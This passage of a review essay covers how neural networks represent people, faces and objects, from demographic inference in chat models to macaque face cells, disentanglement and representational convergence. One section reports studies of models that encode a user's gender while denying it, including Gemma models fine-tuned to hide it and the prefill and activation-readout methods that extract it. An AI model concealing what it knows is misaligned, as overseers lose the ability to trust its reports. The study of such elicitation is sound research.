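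The model's answers hardly reflect this arrangement. Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the predicted answers came to those of the new group. The average gain was about 0.004, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the figure was 3.9%. In one example, 18- to 29-year-olds and 50- to 64-year-olds differed by 11 points in the survey, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7.

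This measure counts only net movement towards the new group's real answers, and it shows that naming the group barely makes the predictions more accurate. The predictions could still change substantially depending on which group the prompt names, because those that moved in the wrong direction would cancel those that moved in the right one. In two of the three kinds of group tested, a prediction for one group was no more likely to be close to that group's answers than to another's.

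The last column of the table comes from an intervention in which Robbani took the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11 for one group and inserted them, at the token that names the identity, while the model was answering for another. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large by chance. After correction for the 12 tests, only the result for race and political ideology remains significant, although that grouping is among those whose internal distances match the survey least well. The groupings with the best match, by age and party or by education and income, show no reliable effect. These null results are ambiguous because he changed only one layer at a time. He ran the intervention only on Mistral-7B.

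The arrangement is also too coarse to predict particular answers, and it agrees with real opinions only after averaging over hundreds of questions. A probe on the head in layer 11 came 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers did, but predicting the average answer of all the other groups, without knowing which group was asked, was more accurate. For groups defined by age and party, this average had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best probe. On individual questions, the correlation between the head's ranking of the groups and the true ranking was between −0.05 and 0.07, while the survey data would have allowed about 0.8.

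This result is compatible with the large effects in Llama-2-Chat because the two studies tested different things. Chen and colleagues added strong vectors and asked for open-ended advice on topics where gender or income obviously matters, while Robbani changed the prompt's wording and looked at the probabilities of multiple-choice answers about public issues. A model may recommend different clothes to men and women and still give nearly the same opinion for both. Neither study measures how much an ordinary chat user's inferred gender or age changes the answers they get.

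### Guesses and refusals in newer models

Newer models differ greatly in how readily they state a guess about the user. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When the models guessed, they mostly chose male, white, urban, well-off and highly educated.

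The prompt asked for these guesses, so the results don't show that the models make them in ordinary conversations. Panda and colleagues also found that answers to the neutral questions resembled answers written for the inferred kind of person, and they take this as evidence that the inferences shape the model's responses. The resemblance could equally mean that the models' default answer suits an educated city dweller, without any inference about the user. The study didn't examine the models' activations.

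A model may have information about its user that it declines to give. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat for the user's gender in an ordinary message, it declined in 88% of conversations and was right in only 10%. When they made its reply begin with "I think the gender of this user is", it was right in 86%. They also applied the *logit lens*, which passes a vector from a middle layer through the network's final output step to see which words the vector favours. In one conversation, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with something else.

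When a model declines to answer, researchers usually can't be sure what it has encoded. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by training the knowledge into the models. They fine-tuned one version of Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions a user might ask about health or lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman, and trained another version on answers that always suited a man. The questions and answers never stated the user's gender, and further examples trained the models to deny knowing it. On new two-option questions that depended on the user's gender, the models did about as well as the original Gemma did when its prompt stated the gender.

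A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, then had to guess the gender from one question and its answer. Its guesses improved when it also received words or features read from the middle layers of the fine-tuned model. The same kind of readout from the original Gemma didn't help. Both models processed the same text, so the improvement must come from what fine-tuning changed, not from clues in the questions. However, the readouts weren't always clear, and one method sometimes produced words for both genders.

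Internal readouts helped less when the model was asked directly for the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can produce its standard denial without using the user's gender, which may then not appear in the activations for that reply at all. A probe can therefore miss information that the same model uses in its next answer. Forcing the reply to begin with words that lead up to the secret worked better than any internal readout and let the smaller model identify the gender more than 90% of the time.

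Training such a model can also make the internal evidence look stronger than it is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained only on examples related to the secret, which biased the activations towards it. This made the readouts unrealistically successful, at least for a companion model that was hiding a secret word. The researchers then mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations to reduce the effect.

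In these models, the user's encoded gender is the same for everyone because it comes from fine-tuning, not the conversation. The experiment shows that internal vectors can reveal an attribute that affects a model's answers even when its replies include denials that it has this information. It doesn't test whether a chat model infers the attribute from what a particular person writes. To test this, researchers could train a model to adapt its answers to a planted clue that varies between users, then check whether a probe detects the inferred attribute on unseen clues.

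## Comparison with face cells and human similarity judgements

The experiments so far compared networks with labels the experimenters chose, such as "older" or "mine". Brain recordings and people's similarity judgements let us compare networks instead with how another system arranges the same faces or objects. If a network arranges faces as a monkey's visual cortex does, the arrangement is less likely to be a quirk of one architecture. But two systems can also agree because they received similar pictures, or because the method of comparison makes agreement easy.

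### Axes in the face patches of monkeys

Macaques have several *face patches*, small regions of the inferotemporal cortex where many cells respond more to faces than to other objects. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) proposed that each cell in one of these, the anterior patch AM, measures a face's position along a single axis in a space of faces. Some AM cells had looked like detectors for particular faces because they respond to only a few individuals.

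To build this space, Chang and Tsao marked 58 landmarks, such as points on the outline of the face, on each of 200 photographs. The landmark positions describe a face's shape. They then warped every photograph to the average shape, which left only differences in appearance, such as complexion. Principal component analysis gave 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, so 50 numbers described a face, and the researchers could turn any 50 numbers into a picture. Two monkeys looked at 2,000 faces generated this way while the researchers recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in AM.

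*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) writes the resulting axis code as

r = c · f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the vector of 50 features, c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. InterFaceGAN's reading n · z has the same form. Suppose a cell responds to only two features, with c = (2, 1) and c₀ = 5. The faces (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, −1) then all produce a response of 10, although they may look quite different. With 50 features, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting the cell. Chang and Tsao confirmed this by constructing very different faces that drew the same response from a cell. The prediction held even for the AM cells that had looked like detectors for individuals.

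If responses are linear in the features, linear regression can also recover the features from the responses. Chang and Tsao fitted the regression to 1,999 of 2,000 faces, predicted the features of the remaining face and generated an image from them. The closest match to a decoded face among 40 candidates was the correct face about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Human participants also matched the reconstructions to the original faces more often than to similar alternatives.

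In Scientific American's *How We Save Face*, Tsao calls the reconstructions "stunningly accurate". Their realism is weaker evidence than the matching test, because the decoder can only produce faces from the 50-dimensional space that also supplied the test faces, so even a wrong answer looks like a plausible person. Caltech's *Cracking the Code of Facial Recognition* says that about 200 neurons are enough to encode any face uniquely, which also goes well beyond what 75% accuracy among 40 candidates shows.

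Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the paper, object that the experiment never established what result would have counted as a failure. They ask whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have fitted the cells any worse. They also doubt that monkeys use these cells to recognise individuals. Monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell other monkeys' faces apart, and destroying the region where researchers usually record face cells has only a small effect on this ability, but severely impairs their ability to judge where another animal is looking. Decoding information from a brain, like getting a good probe score, doesn't show what the information is used for.

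The evidence is also mixed on how much of the face an axis covers. Most of Chang and Tsao's 50 dimensions change several parts of the face at once. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of macaques, and found that AM cells responded mainly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations. A linear code can account for the weak response to combinations, because it adds the contributions of the eyes and the mouth separately. But the strong response to local features suggests that many axes involve fewer parts of the face than the 50 dimensions do.

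### Single cells and single units

The axis code doesn't depend on which coordinates describe the face space. If we rotate the coordinates, each cell's axis rotates with them and the predicted responses stay the same. Chang and Tsao's 50 coordinates didn't match single cells, since each cell was tuned to about six of them on average. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked whether a network could learn coordinates that do.

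They used a *β-VAE*, a variational autoencoder trained to give separate factors their own units. For each picture x, the encoder gives every latent unit a mean μ and a noise level σ. The network draws a number z for each unit from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from these numbers. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

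The first term measures how accurately the network reconstructs the picture, and the second penalizes the information in each unit. A unit that carries no information about the picture has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and its penalty is zero. A unit with σ = 0.1 whose μ² averages 0.99 has a penalty of about 2.3β. In an ordinary variational autoencoder β is 1, so the unit is worth using if it improves the reconstruction term by more than about 2.3. With β = 4, the improvement has to exceed about 9.2. A high β therefore leaves fewer units in use and makes the reconstructions less accurate.

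Higgins and colleagues trained their networks on 2,100 photographs of faces and compared them with existing recordings from 159 AM cells in two monkeys that had seen the same faces. The example network used 11 units. When 300 people chose labels for what each unit changed, such as age or hairstyle, the most popular label received 32.1% of the votes on average, compared with 11.8% by chance. This share ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across units, so some units had no clear everyday meaning.

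The researchers predicted each cell's firing rate from all the units and checked whether one unit received most of the weight in the prediction. By this measure, which they call alignment, the β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative tested, including ordinary autoencoders, a network trained to recognise faces, and the face model that Chang and Tsao had used. The β-VAEs scored about as high as small subsets of the real cells did when compared with the full population. Alignment dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the cells' responses with random linear mixtures of those responses. The match therefore depends on what individual cells encode, whereas representational similarity analysis would give the same result after any rotation of the responses.

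In a further test, the researchers took 62 faces that the network had never seen, estimated each unit's value from its single best-matching cell, and passed the values to the decoder. With the β-VAE, 12 cells were enough to produce recognisable faces. The ordinary autoencoders needed 27 and 30 cells for their best reconstructions.

However, alignment measures how exclusively a cell follows one unit, so a cell can score highly even if it follows that unit weakly. A single unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the best alternative in only about 10% of the cells. The networks also found too few dimensions to describe faces fully, which Higgins and colleagues attribute to the small training set. All the photographs were grey, frontal and evenly lit, without beards or strong expressions, which removed much of the variation that a brain normally has to separate.

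Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, found that a similar network's dimensions were mostly interpretable to human raters and predicted people's brain scans well. But brain scans average over huge numbers of cells, so they can't test whether single cells match single units.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves standing

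Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't identify the separate factors. Suppose that faces vary in two independent factors, age z₁ and smile z₂, which both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent and standard normal. A generator that receives a and b, converts them back into age and smile, and draws the face produces exactly the same range of pictures as one that receives age and smile directly. We therefore cannot tell from the pictures alone which pair is right, however many we have. The same argument applies to other continuous distributions, because we can convert each factor to a normal distribution, rotate, and convert back. Whenever there are at least two factors,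 infinitely many entangled codes fit the data equally well.

A method can therefore separate the factors only with the help of assumptions about the model and the data. The β-VAE gets its assumption from the noise, which is independent in each unit. Suppose that an error in age damages the picture 25 times as much as an equal error in smile, measured by its squared size, and that the network settles on σ = 0.1 for the age unit and σ = 0.5 for the smile unit. If μ² + σ² averages 1 in each, the two units together cost

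½(ln 100 + ln 4) = 3.00,

before multiplication by β. If the network used a and b instead, both units would need a noise level of about 0.14 to rebuild the faces equally well, and the cost would rise to 3.95. Training then favours the separate code. But if age and smile affected the picture equally, both codes would cost the same, and the network would have no reason to prefer either.

The theorem undermines any claim that the data alone make a network represent age in its own unit. The factors may still be found in a trained network, and most of the evidence from probes still holds, because a linear probe can decode age equally well before and after a rotation that changes which unit encodes it.

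Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs on the same faces with different settings and random starting points, and some separated the factors much better than others. The networks' separation scores, computed without the neural data, had a correlation of 0.96 with their alignment to the monkeys' cells. Since the faces were the same for every network, the variation must come from the training. The correlation suggests that, among codes that fit the pictures equally well, the cortex and the better networks tend to learn the same kind. It doesn't show that the cortex learns by the β-VAE's objective, because a different learning rule could produce the same kind of code.

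### Networks trained only to recognise people

In *Deep convolutional neural networks in the face of caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained to identify people from their faces also represented apparent gender, viewpoint and lighting. Gender is useful for identification because two faces that differ in it usually belong to different people, but viewpoint and lighting seem not to be, since they vary between photographs of the same person. Hill and colleagues describe the network's latent space as nested: faces of the same gender lie in the same broad region, each person has a smaller region within it, and each person's pictures are arranged first by lighting and then by viewpoint.

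The training task allows this because it requires pictures of one person to lie closer to each other than to pictures of anyone else, but doesn't require them to coincide. Viewpoint can also be read from the pixels, and even random layers preserve some of that information. Finding it in a trained network therefore shows that training did not erase it, but does not show that the network learned it. In later work with O'Toole, the group found that single units predict gender and viewpoint only weakly, so a classifier has to combine many of them. In the β-VAE, by contrast, one unit can carry most of the information about an attribute.

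In *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models*, Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained to identify faces explained the responses of face cells poorly. A major reason was that lighting and other factors irrelevant to identity affected the cells more than they affected the networks' units. The hand-built face model did better, and the only network to equal it on some sets of faces was trained to classify objects other than faces. A network trained on identity can therefore match the cells poorly even when a classifier can detect lighting from its activity, because lighting accounts for too little of that activity.

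Comparisons with human brains also show that networks can contain information without weighting it as the brain does. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021), trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in brain scans than untrained ones. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the scans improved the match by a further 124%. The networks had most of the features the brain uses, but in different proportions. A comparison made after fitting is weaker evidence of how the network itself arranges objects, because part of the arrangement comes from the brain data.

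### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

These comparisons summarise a cell's response to a picture as a single number. Chang and Tsao, for example, decoded faces from responses between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that face cells use two different codes within that period (*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*).

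They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described every picture with 60 features from AlexNet, a network trained to classify objects. For each cell, they fitted one axis to its responses to faces and another to its responses to objects. If the cell used a single axis for everything, as AlexNet's own units do, the two fitted axes should agree. Across cells, the correlations between the two axes were only 0.16 and −0.07 in the first two dimensions of the feature space, and the axis for faces explained none of the variance in responses to objects. This partly answers Rossion and Taubert's question about fruit, because it shows that a linear model fitted to the wrong kind of picture can fail.

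When Shi, Bi and colleagues fitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows, the axes for faces and objects both initially pointed towards the part of the space that contains faces, which would help a cell detect faces. After about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed, and in 62% of cells in the middle patch it reversed direction in the first two dimensions. The cells also became sensitive to finer features, which improved the reconstruction of individual faces. No such switch occurred for objects.

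AlexNet passes each picture through its layers once, so its units don't switch in this way. Its features can therefore closely match the average response over a quarter of a second even if the two systems work differently. Most of the evidence in this debate, including the recordings that Higgins and colleagues used, comes from Tsao's laboratory or its collaborators. Independent recordings that follow the responses over time would be especially useful.

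### Fitting dimensions to odd-one-out choices

For objects in general, researchers can compare networks with people without recording the internal activity of either. In the *odd-one-out task*, a participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the others. This choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair in the context of the third. Among a dog, a horse and a car, the car is the odd one out, but replacing the horse with a train makes the dog the odd one out.

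The analysis gives every object i a vector xᵢ whose numbers can't be negative, and measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product xᵢ · xⱼ. The probability that a participant treats i and j as the pair, and so rejects k, is

P = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].

Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for transport, with dog = (2, 0), horse = (1.5, 0.5) and car = (0, 2). The dot products are 3 for dog and horse, 1 for horse and car, and 0 for dog and car. The model predicts that 84% of participants will reject the car, 11% the dog and 4% the horse. Fitting starts with more dimensions than necessary and adjusts the vectors to make the observed choices as probable as possible. A penalty on the size of the numbers in the vectors pushes most of them towards zero, and dimensions that no longer contribute drop out.

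The restriction to non-negative numbers and the penalty also determine which dimensions the model learns. Without them, we could rotate all the vectors together without changing any dot product, so the choices alone couldn't distinguish a dimension for animals from a mixture of animals and transport. Locatello and colleagues identified the same problem for unlabelled pictures. The solution is again to make an assumption, in this case that each object has only a few properties, each to some positive degree.

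Hebart, Zheng and colleagues fitted 49 dimensions to 1.46 million human choices about 1,854 objects (*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, 2020). The participants judged only a small fraction of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects. The method still works because it estimates fewer than 100,000 numbers, and each object occurs in thousands of judgements.

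### Language models and vision networks on the same task

Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to a language model and to a multimodal model, which can also process pictures. They fitted 66 dimensions to the models' 4.7 million judgements about the same 1,854 objects. These were largely interpretable and grouped objects into categories much as the human dimensions do. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in brain scans, including in regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places.

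These dimensions describe the models' choices, but they don't show that the models compute with 66 numbers, because the researchers fitted the vectors to the models' answers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg look only at a network's internals, so by their standard the result is evidence about behaviour that an internal code would still have to explain. Human writing also contains many statements that dogs and horses are animals, so a model trained on it could give human-like answers by relying on the categories in that text.

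*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) looks more directly at the internal representations that language models form when they have to infer a concept from examples in the prompt. These converged on a structure that was stable across contexts, predicted human judgements and matched brain activity. The models had learned only from text, so they did not need to see or touch the objects to form these representations. However, as with the maps of cities, the match may show how much of the world's structure is already present in ordinary writing.

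Text seems to convey some properties of objects better than others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared ratings of 4,442 words by people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings were close to people's for properties such as emotion, but less close for sensory and motor experience. GPT-4's ratings were closer than GPT-3.5's, which the researchers link to its additional training on pictures. The two models probably differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pictures. Both models are also now old.

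In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) extracted dimensions from vision networks to compare with the human ones. The human dimensions mostly reflected semantic properties, such as being an animal or a tool, while the networks' mostly reflected visual properties. Many of the networks' dimensions were easy to interpret and seemed to match human ones, but the matches were only approximate, and the networks applied these dimensions less consistently than one would expect if each stood for a specific property.

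A network can make the same similarity judgements as people while relying on different properties. Asked to choose the odd one out from a tangerine, a banana and a basketball, a person is likely to choose the basketball because the others are fruit, while a network that relies on shape and colour might choose the banana. With a dog, a wolf and a car, both would choose the car. Objects of the same kind usually look alike, so high overall agreement does not show which properties the network used. Testing triplets in which appearance and category conflict would be more informative than adding more ordinary triplets.

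Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, also found that a linear transformation fitted to human judgements from one dataset substantially improved the match on two others. The vision networks therefore contained more of the information behind the judgements than the distances between their untransformed representations showed. The networks represented some concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal and sports-related objects. Whether an object is royal depends mostly on social convention, which pictures show less directly than they show what kind of animal something is.

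### Whether agreement shows that systems track the world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such agreement is not a coincidence. They propose that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises this view as treating images and texts as projections of one underlying reality. Brain activity would be another projection, so the factors that make models more similar to each other should also make them more similar to brains.

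The most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis is agreement between models trained on text and models trained on images, because text and images have almost no format in common. Whether this agreement grows with model size depends on the measure. A common one, *nearest-neighbour overlap*, counts how many of an item's closest neighbours are the same in both models. Others, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

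These can give different results. Suppose that two models place six objects on a line.

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every object has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is perfect. But the vehicles lie between the animals and the fruit in A, while the fruit lies between the animals and the vehicles in B. The correlation between the two models' distance tables is only 0.37.

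Raw scores on either kind of measure can also rise for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger and colleagues identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Wider layers change the score that unrelated representations reach by chance. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.5 for 2,304. Scores in neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real increase is smaller, but larger models would still score higher even if their representations had not converged.

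To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues measured the scores that arise without any real correspondence. They repeatedly shuffled the items in one model, so that "dog" in one might be matched with "truck" in the other, and compared the models again. After the correction, CKA and other global measures mostly stopped rising with model size, but nearest-neighbour overlap still rose. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the models' representations became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only local neighbourhoods converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour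 overlap.

The correction may itself remove a real effect. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the trend in CKA can disappear because the correction applies to the maximum over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. The finding that more capable models increasingly agree on which things are most alike has held up in all of these tests, but it is much weaker than the claim that they share a single representation of the world.

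Even if convergence were measured perfectly, its cause would remain uncertain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. Models might instead agree because they picked up the same spurious correlations. The generators that Badrinath and colleagues stitched together all learned from the same celebrity photographs. Text and image models don't share a dataset in this way, but people wrote the texts and took the photographs, and they tend to write about and photograph the same things. The models may therefore converge on the world as people record it, including what people leave out or get wrong.

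Researchers could test these explanations in a simulated world, where they would know the true state, by training two networks on samples with different biases. If larger networks came closer to the true state as well as to each other, shared data could not explain the convergence. If each network kept the bias of its own sample, agreement between networks trained on the internet would reflect the internet more than the world.

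Human judgements provide another check, since people should be approaching the same representation if it reflects reality. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the size and architecture of the vision networks they tested had essentially no effect on agreement with people, while the training data and objective had a much larger effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that greater scale alone leads every system to the same representation, and fit better with the idea that models converge only as their data and tasks become more alike.

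## Networks with the same output and different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that draw the same picture but compute it very differently. This difference is unexpected if capable networks converge on one way of representing the world, because two networks that do the same task perfectly should then also work in much the same way.

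### A skull evolved and a skull copied

Each of these networks draws only one picture. It receives the position of a pixel (x, y and the distance from the centre) and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. We can also draw the activity of any hidden unit at every pixel, which shows how the network builds up the picture.

People evolved the original networks on Picbreeder, a website that showed users 15 pictures at a time. Users picked the ones they liked, and the site produced the next 15 by randomly changing the networks that generated them, sometimes adding units or connections. Many users had no particular goal. They could continue from each other's pictures, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

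Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull image by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce error. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Only 24 units compute a new pattern, and some of these correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, most units show an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

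A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose the skull's eyes are at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and b(u) is a function that equals 1 when u is near 0 and 0 elsewhere. One network computes

w · b(|x| − 0.5),

and another computes

w₁ · b(x + 0.5) + w₂ · b(x − 0.5).

The networks draw the same eyes when all three weights are set to 1. Doubling w brightens both eyes, but doubling w₁ brightens only the left one.

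Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of test on the real networks by varying one weight at a time. In the evolved skull, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple, a single weight swung the stem. Changing single weights in the trained skull distorted it in many places and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple, some weights changed the apple's size, but they also changed the stem.

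The trained network might be just as orderly in different coordinates, since a property need not have its own unit. To check this, the researchers applied principal component analysis to each layer, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. The contrast remained when they changed weights along random directions, which removes any advantage of having one unit per property. It also appeared in networks with a more common type of unit. However, the researchers analysed only three pictures (the skull, the apple and a butterfly) and judged the results by eye. Their figures show selected sweeps, although they published the full set.

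### Fractured and unified representations

Kumar and colleagues call the internal organisation of the network trained to produce the skull image a *fractured entangled representation*. The network represents one regularity, such as the shape of an eye, in several disconnected pieces (fractured), and changing one thing also changes others that should be independent (entangled). This entanglement concerns how the weights compute the picture, so it differs from the overlap between attribute directions. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity occurs once and independent features stay separate.

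*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem as one of two representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention. The two skull networks produce the same output at every possible pixel, so no test of their output alone could tell them apart.

Kumar and colleagues expect large models to be fractured partly because of the order in which they learn. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, so later changes built on it. A language model sees arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may learn some arithmetic just for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

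They also cite inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. Studies of internal computation also suggest that some models do arithmetic with a set of rules, each applying only to a certain range of numbers.

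### From one picture to a large model

Little in the skull network's training favored learning symmetry. It was trained on all 65,536 pixels of one picture, so learning each half separately could produce the same error as learning one shared rule. A face generator has to draw matching eyes for many different faces, which makes a shared rule much more useful. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might unify the representation, and suggest testing this.

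The comparison also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. The evolved networks started small, grew gradually and survived because people liked their pictures and could develop them further. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it was used to reproduce a given Picbreeder image. Training towards a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

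The behavioural evidence is weaker still. A model could make the error with chickens because it has a separate procedure for adding animals, or because it has one procedure and passes it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 no longer made this error, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned more special cases. Neither the errors nor their disappearance can therefore settle the question, and experiments on the internals of large models are needed.

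Smooth edits in face generators change a latent code or an activation and leave the weights alone, as Kumar and colleagues note. Moving a code through latent space is more like moving x and y across the skull picture than changing the network's weights. Both skull networks produce a perfect picture as x and y change. A fractured generator could likewise produce smooth edits wherever its training covered the codes well, so these edits don't show that large networks are unified.

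Other experiments on generators come closer to a test. Switching off 20 units removed many trees from generated images of churches and left the buildings in place, which would be difficult if the network's representations of trees and buildings were thoroughly entangled. Adding a gender direction to the weights of a diffusion model also changed the person in the image coherently. But in both cases, the researchers had searched for units or a direction that would work. In the Picbreeder networks, even moving the weights in random directions changed the images in an orderly way. A comparable test would change randomly chosen weights in a large generator and measure how often the two eyes in a generated face still matched.

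### Regular representations from gradient descent

Gradient descent can produce more regular networks with an added penalty, according to Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, whose team includes two of Kumar's co-authors. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the main network's activity and reconstruct it. The main network then had to minimise

task error + λ × reconstruction error,

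where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers rescaled the activity first, so the main network couldn't lower the penalty just by making all its activity weaker.

With this penalty, networks that drew the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric and regular units, though not from every random starting point. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution may not be necessary. But the penalty directly rewards compressible activity, so regular-looking units are not surprising. A more informative test would be whether changing a single weight now alters both wings together.

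They also tested the penalty on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. Such networks often fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, it took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the new penalty to its attention weights cut the median to 8,000 steps in the best version.

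Some of the gain doesn't depend on the autoencoder learning anything. In another version, the median number of steps to generalise was 13,000 with a trained autoencoder and 33,000 with one whose random weights never changed. A narrow bottleneck alone may therefore help by making the network treat different problems in similar ways. But in the version that reached 8,000 steps, a fixed autoencoder stopped seven of eight networks from generalising within the time allowed. The penalty also adds computation to every step, so training time falls by less than the twelvefold reduction in steps.

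Other work suggests that transformers can learn factored representations without such a penalty. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data generated by several parts whose states are independent given what the network has seen. For five parts with three states each, a table of all combinations needs 3⁵ = 243 numbers, while storing each part's probabilities separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10, because the probabilities for each part sum to 1. The paper proposes that transformers use the smaller format, with each part in its own set of directions, perpendicular to those of the other parts.

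*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that a network causally uses separate codes of this kind for two interacting agents. In one experiment, linear reconstructions of the probabilities for each agent's hidden state reached an R² of at least 0.998 after training. The R² was already at least 0.83 before training, so most of this score isn't evidence that the network learned to separate the agents.

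Both papers concern whether activations represent independent things separately. Their results count against the claim that gradient descent always entangles independent things, but they don't show whether the network computes each representation in a unified way. Two agents can have separate directions in the activations even if the weights compute each agent's state in several redundant ways.

### Testing what a network learns next

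Fracture would matter in practice if it made new tasks harder to learn. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses an *inductive-bias probe* to examine how a trained network generalises from a few new examples. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. Unlike an ordinary probe, an inductive-bias probe does not read the network's activations.

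Researchers choose a candidate world model that assigns a state to every input, such as the board position after a sequence of Othello moves. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so any two move sequences that lead to the same board have the same label. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting each time from the same pretrained network.

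If the network generalises by means of the board, it should give two sequences with the same board the same prediction every time. It should also often give different predictions for different boards. With m(x) as the prediction for sequence x, the two scores are

R = P[m(x) = m(x′) | same state]

D = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | different states].

Both scores are necessary because a network that always predicts 1 would do perfectly on R. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

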